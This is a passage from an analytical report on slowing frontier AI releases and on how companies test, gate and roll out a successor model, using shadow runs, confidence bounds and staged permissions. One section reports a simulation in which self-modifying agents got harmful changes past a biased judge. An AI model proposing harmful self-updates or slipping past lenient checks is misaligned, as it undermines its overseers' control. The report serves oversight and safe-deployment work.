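| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months later, and about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

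A six-week delay has such a small effect because research continues during it. Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, so they lose only about 5% to 7% of that time. Lifland thinks the effect is slightly larger than estimated. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, though researchers can still work with the previous model during each wait, and that model is only slightly weaker.

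All these figures depend on one model of a process that has not happened yet, and Lifland stresses that the waiting-period estimates are uncertain. Critics think the steps are too small in any case. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving towards a canyon in thick fog.

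### Using the time to test

Slowing down doesn't by itself teach a lab more about a new model. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it had no launch test for sycophancy and no rule requiring anyone to act on the testers' doubts. If it had waited another month without adding either, it would probably have released the same model in May.

By the rule of three, a lab that checks 50,000 realistic replies a day for 14 days and never sees a particular failure can be 95% confident that the failure happens less than once in about 230,000 replies. If the lab checks no replies, it learns nothing from the wait. Anthropic's rule blocks only the use of a new model to improve future models' capabilities, so testers and safety researchers can work with the model from the first day, but the rule doesn't require them to run any particular test.

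Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that labs must use the time they gain wisely. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the pretraining delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. A delay that depends on results is more useful than one with a fixed end date, provided someone has defined a satisfactory result. Otherwise, a lab under pressure can decide in January that whatever it has achieved is enough.

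Outsiders can't easily tell how Anthropic is using the six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a set of models and be moving to the next stage of training anyway. Another replied that faking a delay after such a public statement would be so serious that an employee would probably expose it. Anthropic could provide better evidence than either argument by publishing the tests it runs during the delay and their results.

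Some problems also take time to appear, however hard people look. Users may come to rely on a flattering model over months, and a security hole may stay hidden until an outsider thinks of the right attack. A longer trial with real users can reveal such problems when a larger internal test can't.

### Does competition punish the lab that waits?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. On METR's trend, the length of task that a rival's models can complete would grow by about 30% in that time.

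Lifland's estimate implies that the delay harms Anthropic less. If it sets research back by only two or three days, it does little to slow AI development, but it also does little to weaken Anthropic's research position. The company may still lose sales if its next product comes out six weeks late. It probably loses more by pausing general releases, since customers can switch to a competitor's new model straight away.

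Anthropic's shares jumped after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But investors may have been reacting to other news, and one day's share price can't show whether customers will leave.

Amodei argues that competition can also reward caution. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his call to slow down, although Parekh notes that the head of the chip maker Nvidia had opposed the idea two days earlier.

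Amodei concedes that this strategy involves a tension, because leading gives a lab more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes other labs to race for it too, and that Anthropic could still set an example from second place. He also considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low, so getting other labs to copy them would not justify the extra speed.

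Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why a lab might refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well if their own lab builds the most powerful AI first, and 60% if a rival does. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall chance is 70%. Now suppose a delay raises the rival's chance of being first from 50% to 60%. To keep the overall chance at 70%, the lab would have to use the delay to raise the chance that things go well if it wins from 80% to 85% (0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60% = 70%). On these invented figures, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work during the delay raises that chance by more than five points, and a delay without such work lowers the overall chance.

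The calculation also assumes the rival keeps developing AI. A legal waiting period for every US lab would remove much of the penalty for waiting, but Chinese competition would still penalize it. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead would allow without such an agreement.

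## How should a deployer decide and carry out a switch?

Once a lab has released a successor, each company that uses the old model has to decide when to switch, and many leave it too late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved open-source projects off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and estimated that 82% of them came after the old model's shutdown date. Kim's reviewers classed only 40% of these late changes as repairs to a live service, so not every late change meant a broken product. Many open-source projects are hobby projects, so businesses may do better.

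Developers with more notice moved earlier. When Anthropic retired three Claude models with 60 to 76 days' notice, developers made at least 86% of the changes late, compared with 14% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Leaving the OpenAI service required a rewrite, which may also have encouraged planning. Few developers seem to have compared the old and new models before switching, as only 4.5% of their notes on the changes mention a test suite.

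### Weighing the gain against the added harm

A deployer should switch when the expected gain is larger than the added expected harm plus the cost of migrating, unless waiting to learn more would be better. Only added harm counts, because the predecessor makes mistakes too. If the provider has already announced a retirement date, the deployer will pay most of the migration cost anyway, so switching early only brings that cost forward.

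Abbas and colleagues write a similar rule as a formula. When everything is in money, it becomes:

net value = value of completed work − running costs − retries − human review − Σ *p*ₖ*L*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the chance that a request causes failure *k*, and *L*ₖ is the damage caused by failure *k*. They leave the worst failures, such as a severe clinical error, out of the sum and instead set a maximum probability for each. They rule out any model that exceeds a maximum, however much money it would save. They also want *L*ₖ to include losses to customers and bystanders, and want each maximum to hold for every affected group as well as on average.

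A hypothetical travel insurer illustrates the value of waiting. Its assistant handles 100,000 requests a month. The successor would resolve 10,000 more of them without help from staff, saving $2 each, or $20,000 a month. A serious error, such as promising cover that a customer doesn't have, costs $5,000, and the predecessor makes one a month.

Suppose the staff think there is an 80% chance that the successor makes one serious error a month, like the current model, and a 20% chance that it makes 51. Switching today would add $50,000 of expected harm a month (20% × 50 × $5,000), giving the insurer an average net loss of $30,000 a month. The staff could instead spend three days testing the successor on copies of 10,000 real requests. If its error rate is 51 a month, it would make about five serious errors in the test, with less than a 1% chance of making none. If its rate is one a month, it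 would have about a 90% chance of making none. If the insurer switches only when the test finds no serious errors, it gains about $14,000 a month on average.

Three days of testing are worthwhile here because the result could change the decision. Once no likely result would change it, more testing only delays the gain from switching.

### Switching only when the lower bound is high enough

A stricter rule comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program's way of choosing actions is called its policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, wanted to replace a working policy without risking a worse one. The user chooses a minimum level of performance, such as the current policy's estimated performance, and an acceptable chance of error, such as 5%. The method then has four steps:

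1. Set aside four-fifths of the data.
2. Use the remaining fifth to choose one candidate policy.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the data set aside.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found" and keep the current policy.

Setting data aside matters because the best of 20 candidates on any set of questions has probably also been lucky on those questions.

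The same rule works for a change of language model. In the support company example, the successor fixed 56 mistakes and introduced 24 on 400 questions. The 95% lower bound on the 8-point gain is about 4 points, so the company would switch. With only 50 questions and the same proportions (7 fixed, 3 introduced), the bound would be about −2 points, so the company would keep the predecessor even though its best estimate would still be a gain of 8 points.

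The main objection to the rule is that it can reject real improvements for a long time. In one of Thomas and colleagues' simulations, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With only 50 recorded attempts, the method's strictest bound never allowed a change of policy, but with 900 it did allow improvements. Across all the simulations that used this car, the methods were more cautious than the user had asked, wrongly approving a policy less than 0.6% of the time when the user had allowed 5%.

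The software company Verint applied a similar rule. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint chose Qwen3-32B from 11 candidates for most uses. On the company's own questions, Qwen3-32B was right 9.8 percentage points more often than the old model, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2. It was also faster and cheaper.

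Gemma 3 27B scored 0.6 points better than Verint's old model on one test and 3.4 points better on another, but Verint dropped it because the uncertainty interval for each difference included a decline. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that their small tests may have eliminated some good models. Their best automatic judge marked an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers to the company's own questions as correct, so they had people grade a sample and accounted for the judge's errors when comparing models.

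A strict rule can still be unsafe if the judge is lenient. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) simulated a lower-bound rule for agents that propose changes to themselves, where about half the changes were harmful. When the judge greatly overrated the changes and its bias was left uncorrected, the rule accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. With a correction, it accepted none. But when the judge was unbiased, the corrected rule accepted only 52.6% of the good changes with 5,000 samples per measure, and it needed 20,000 to accept them all.

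The risk of a wrong approval also grows as a company repeats the test. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper on this point. Over *k* rounds, the chance of approving at least one policy that is too weak can be up to *k* times the chance for one round. A company that tests four successors a year with a 5% risk each time could therefore have up to a 20% chance of making at least one bad switch that year.

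### How many clean requests the insurer needs

The insurer's staff test the successor on 3,000 requests and find no serious errors. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is 1 in 1,000 requests. At that rate, the successor would make 100 serious errors a month, which would cost $500,000, compared with a gain of $20,000.

The gain offsets four extra errors a month, so the successor breaks even at five a month, or 1 in 20,000 requests. The staff need about 60,000 requests without such an error (3 × 20,000) to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to that level.

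They could instead use an average estimate. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before testing, the expected rate after *n* clean requests is 1/(*n* + 2). After 3,000 clean requests, this gives 33 serious errors a month, still far too many. The expected rate reaches 1 in 20,000 after about 20,000 clean requests.

Both calculations ignore the predecessor. If the staff have some confidence that the successor is no worse, the method that Littlewood and colleagues developed for reactor software gives much lower figures:

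| What the insurer relies on | Clean requests needed |
|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 60,000 |
| Average estimate, with all rates equally likely at first | 20,000 |
| 50% confidence that the successor is no worse | about 7,000 |
| 95% confidence that the successor is no worse | about 500 |

The last two rows assume that the predecessor makes one serious error in 100,000 requests. The 95% confidence is also hard to justify for rare errors. For an insurer that can afford a few $5,000 mistakes, an average is a better basis than the upper bound, because the decision rule compares expected costs. The upper bound makes more sense if a run of errors could ruin the company.

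The staff can collect these requests by giving the successor a share of live traffic or by doing a shadow run on every request. The table assumes that the successor is as safe as the predecessor and makes no serious errors during the test.

| | 2% live trial | 20% live trial | Full shadow run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per month | 2,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Time to reach 20,000 | 10 months | 1 month | 6 days |
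| Time to reach 60,000 | 30 months | 3 months | 18 days |
| Requests in a 60-day notice period | 4,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Savings lost before reaching 60,000 | $588,000 | $48,000 | $12,000 |
| Serious errors a month that reach customers, if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Only the shadow run can meet both standards within 60 days. The 2% trial can't meet either in that time. The 20% trial can meet the average standard but not the stricter one, and it puts many more customers at risk than the 2% trial.

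Somebody still has to check the replies. At one minute each, 60,000 replies would take 1,000 hours. But to find false promises of cover, the checker needs to read only the replies that promise cover. If those are one in ten, and a program can reliably pick them out, the work falls to about 100 hours.

A single serious error doesn't prove that the successor is worse. If it makes one in 100,000 requests, the same rate as the predecessor, it has a 45% chance of making at least one in 60,000. If the staff see one serious error, they need about 95,000 requests in total to meet the 95% standard. The shadow run would take about 29 days to reach that number, so the insurer should start early enough to extend it.

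### Written requirements and gates

In April 2026, Chishti and colleagues proposed that deployers write measurable requirements for a model, called production contracts, before a new version arrives. Tests are grouped by the kind of risk they address. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with its requirement and blocks the update for review if any group falls short.

In their example, a company that uses a model to write code requires a pass rate above 95% on database tests, the correct format in every structured output, and no security violations. Because the gate scores each group separately, better database code can't make up for a security violation. The travel insurer might require its assistant to hand every medical emergency to a person and never to promise cover that the policy excludes.

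In their small trial on Claude models, the researchers ran each of the 25 prompts three to five times. Besides the empty outputs mentioned earlier, they saw one model write JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python and another wrap its output in extra data. They used Claude's website, which didn't show exact version numbers, so they could only roughly track which version they were testing.

They describe the trial as exploratory and acknowledge that they chose the pass marks by intuition. They also don't know how to tell whether a set of tests covers the behaviour that matters, or how many runs are enough. Five are too few for many purposes, since a model that breaks a rule in 10% of runs will pass five in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Even after 100 runs with no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3%.

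A gate should also record why an answer failed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 300 prompts with precise instructions, 50 times each. Sol scored 3.9 points lower under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking ignored small differences in format, so a deployer could probably fix the format of its answers instead of rejecting the model.

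The deployer may also need to rewrite the model's instructions. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Tursio updated a tool that turns plain-language questions into database searches. With the old instructions, the tool passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k but only 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. For example, when a question about change over time implied date order but didn't explicitly ask for it, GPT-4.1 no longer sorted the results by date.

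New instructions brought the pass rate on GPT-4.1 back to 100%. The first migration took a couple of months, and later ones took a couple of weeks. The 100% pass rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the staff rewrote the instructions until the tests passed. If they had set some questions aside until the end, as Thomas and colleagues do with their data, they could have tested whether the changes also help with new questions.

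### From saved questions to real customers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing a new controller on saved cases and in simulations, then in a shadow run, then on a small part of the real system. The new controller should take over fully only after its operators have tested the monitoring and the way back. The travel insurer could fit the same order into 60 days:

| Days | Stage | Requests | Reasons to stop or go back |
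|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Saved questions and past incidents | 3,000 | The successor fails a written requirement |
| 8–25 | Shadow run | 60,000 copies | A serious error, until staff understand its cause |
| 26–32 | 5% of live requests | about 1,200 | A serious error, or more complaints or transfers to staff than a preset limit |
| 33–39 | 25% of live requests | about 5,800 | The same |
| 40–60 | All requests, with the predecessor ready to take over | about 70,000 | The same |

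If the staff change the successor's instructions during the shadow run, Lonkar's method requires a new sample. A small correction to the tone may not justify a new one, but a new rule about cover would.

A live trial shows how customers react, which a shadow run can't. It also uses real requests, and no recorded set fully matches live traffic, according to *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026). But a short live trial is poor at finding rare errors. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a new version for 24 to 48 hours. For the insurer, that is at most about 670 requests. Even if none of them produced a serious error, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1 in 220. Such a trial can still catch slow replies, broken formats and a sharp rise in complaints.

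The staff should set the limits before the trial begins, allowing for how often they will check them. If they compare the two models every day for 30 days, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, they have about a 79% chance of at least one. A slightly higher limit, or a weekly check of common problems, avoids many needless reversals. A single serious error should still stop the trial at once.

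The digital bank Nubank, which has more than 100 million users, took a similar approach with an assistant that answers questions about card deliveries. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that the bank started each new version on 1% of traffic. When it moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model did not look up the customer's data before answering unless instructed to. Adding one instruction fixed this. The GPT-5 version then failed less often than the GPT-4.1 one on every test except conciseness, and it did better with customers.

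Versions of the assistant that failed fewer of the bank's tests also got higher customer ratings. This is encouraging for companies that rely on tests, but there were only about ten versions, and most of the changes were to tools and instructions. The bank's automatic judges also agreed with its specialists only 73% to 89% of the time.

A deployer should track errors separately from its main measure of success. In 2024 the software company Intercom moved its support agent, Fin, from ChatGPT to Claude because Claude resolved the highest share of questions across millions of answers, according to Fortune (2024). But when Fin received more of each conversation's history, it resolved more questions and also made more false promises, according to notes for the podcast The Experimentation Edge. A change to its instructions removed the false promises and kept most of the improvement.

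Intercom tests even one-character changes to Fin's instructions on live traffic. The company considers a success rate of 20% to 30% healthy for its experiments, so most changes that its staff thought worth trying don't help. Staged rollout is standard for ordinary software, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied it for models whose inputs keep changing. Companies mostly use rules of thumb to choose how much traffic each stage gets and how long it lasts.

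### What a shadow run misses when the model acts

In a shadow run, the predecessor still handles the real tasks. This makes little difference when a model answers single questions, but an agent's first action affects everything that follows. Suppose the predecessor asks a customer for a booking number, while the successor would have asked for a date of birth. The customer replies with a booking number, so the rest of the conversation doesn't show what the successor would have done.

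The staff can still compare the two models one step at a time, giving the successor the real history and recording its next action. But this hides mistakes that build up over several steps. If the successor would have deleted the wrong file at step 3 and then made things worse while trying to repair the damage, the shadow run records only the deletion, because at step 4 the successor sees the predecessor's intact files.

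The successor must also not carry out its actions during the shadow run, or a customer could get two refunds. The company can simulate the results of those actions, as OpenAI did to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave in internal use, but a poor simulation can hide faults or create new ones. Two models can't control one robot at the same time, so in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) the shadow run takes place in a parallel simulator.

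Lonkar suggests adding a step between a shadow run and real use, in which the successor proposes actions and a person approves or rejects them. This lets the deployer see how the successor handles the results of its own choices while limiting the damage. It works only if the reviewers read the proposals carefully, which becomes harder when nearly all of them are fine.

### When there is no way back

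A company can return to the predecessor only while the provider still offers it. The insurer moves all requests to the successor on day 40 of its schedule, which leaves 21 days to discover a problem and switch back. A company that switches on the last day of the notice period cannot switch back, however carefully it planned its limits. "No Solution Found" doesn't help either once the old model is gone.

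The company therefore needs a fallback that will outlast the predecessor. It could be another model that has passed the same tests, or a reduced service in which staff handle the difficult requests. Staff should test the fallback and make sure it alerts them when it takes over. Kim found that the product had failed silently in about 8% of the genuine migrations that reviewers checked. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared.

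Restoring the old model also doesn't undo what the new one did. Customers will already have read a leaked address, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment. If the successor saved notes about customers to a shared memory, the old model will read them, so the company may also have to restore an earlier copy of the memory. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before the trial and putting stricter controls on them. For example, an agent could move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them directly.

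### Drafting, clinical care and agents with wide permissions

How much to test depends mainly on what an error costs and who can catch it. If users read and edit every draft from a writing tool, a bad sentence may cost a dollar's worth of their time. With that cost and the insurer's other figures, 100 extra errors a month would cost only $100, compared with a gain of $20,000. In that case, a few hundred tests followed by a short live trial are enough. Keeping the old model available as an option for a few weeks costs little and spares users who rely on its style a sudden change.

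In a clinical tool, a deployer shouldn't let savings offset severe errors. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that high-risk uses begin with a shadow run, followed by a limited rollout with stopping rules set in advance.

Testing alone often can't show that a clinical tool is safe enough. Suppose a hospital allows at most one severe error in 100,000 requests and handles 2,000 requests a month. To show with 95% confidence that the tool meets that limit, it would need 300,000 requests without a severe error, which would take more than 12 years. The hospital therefore has to reduce the harm an error can do, for example by limiting the tool to a few tasks and having a clinician check each recommendation. The old model has the same testing problem, so the hospital shouldn't assume that keeping it is the safe choice.

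For an agent with wide permissions, the share of traffic is a poor measure of risk, because an agent that handles 1% of requests can still delete a whole database. The company should widen the successor's permissions in steps. At first the agent might only read records, then propose changes for approval, then make small reversible changes by itself. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests returning to the old version if monitoring detects leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool use.

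Abbas and colleagues suggest separating a model's ability to write about an action from its permission to carry it out. On its first day, a successor could explain a refund while a separate check determines whether the refund is paid. Because that check stays in place when the model changes, the company can use the successor's better explanations before knowing how far to trust it with money.
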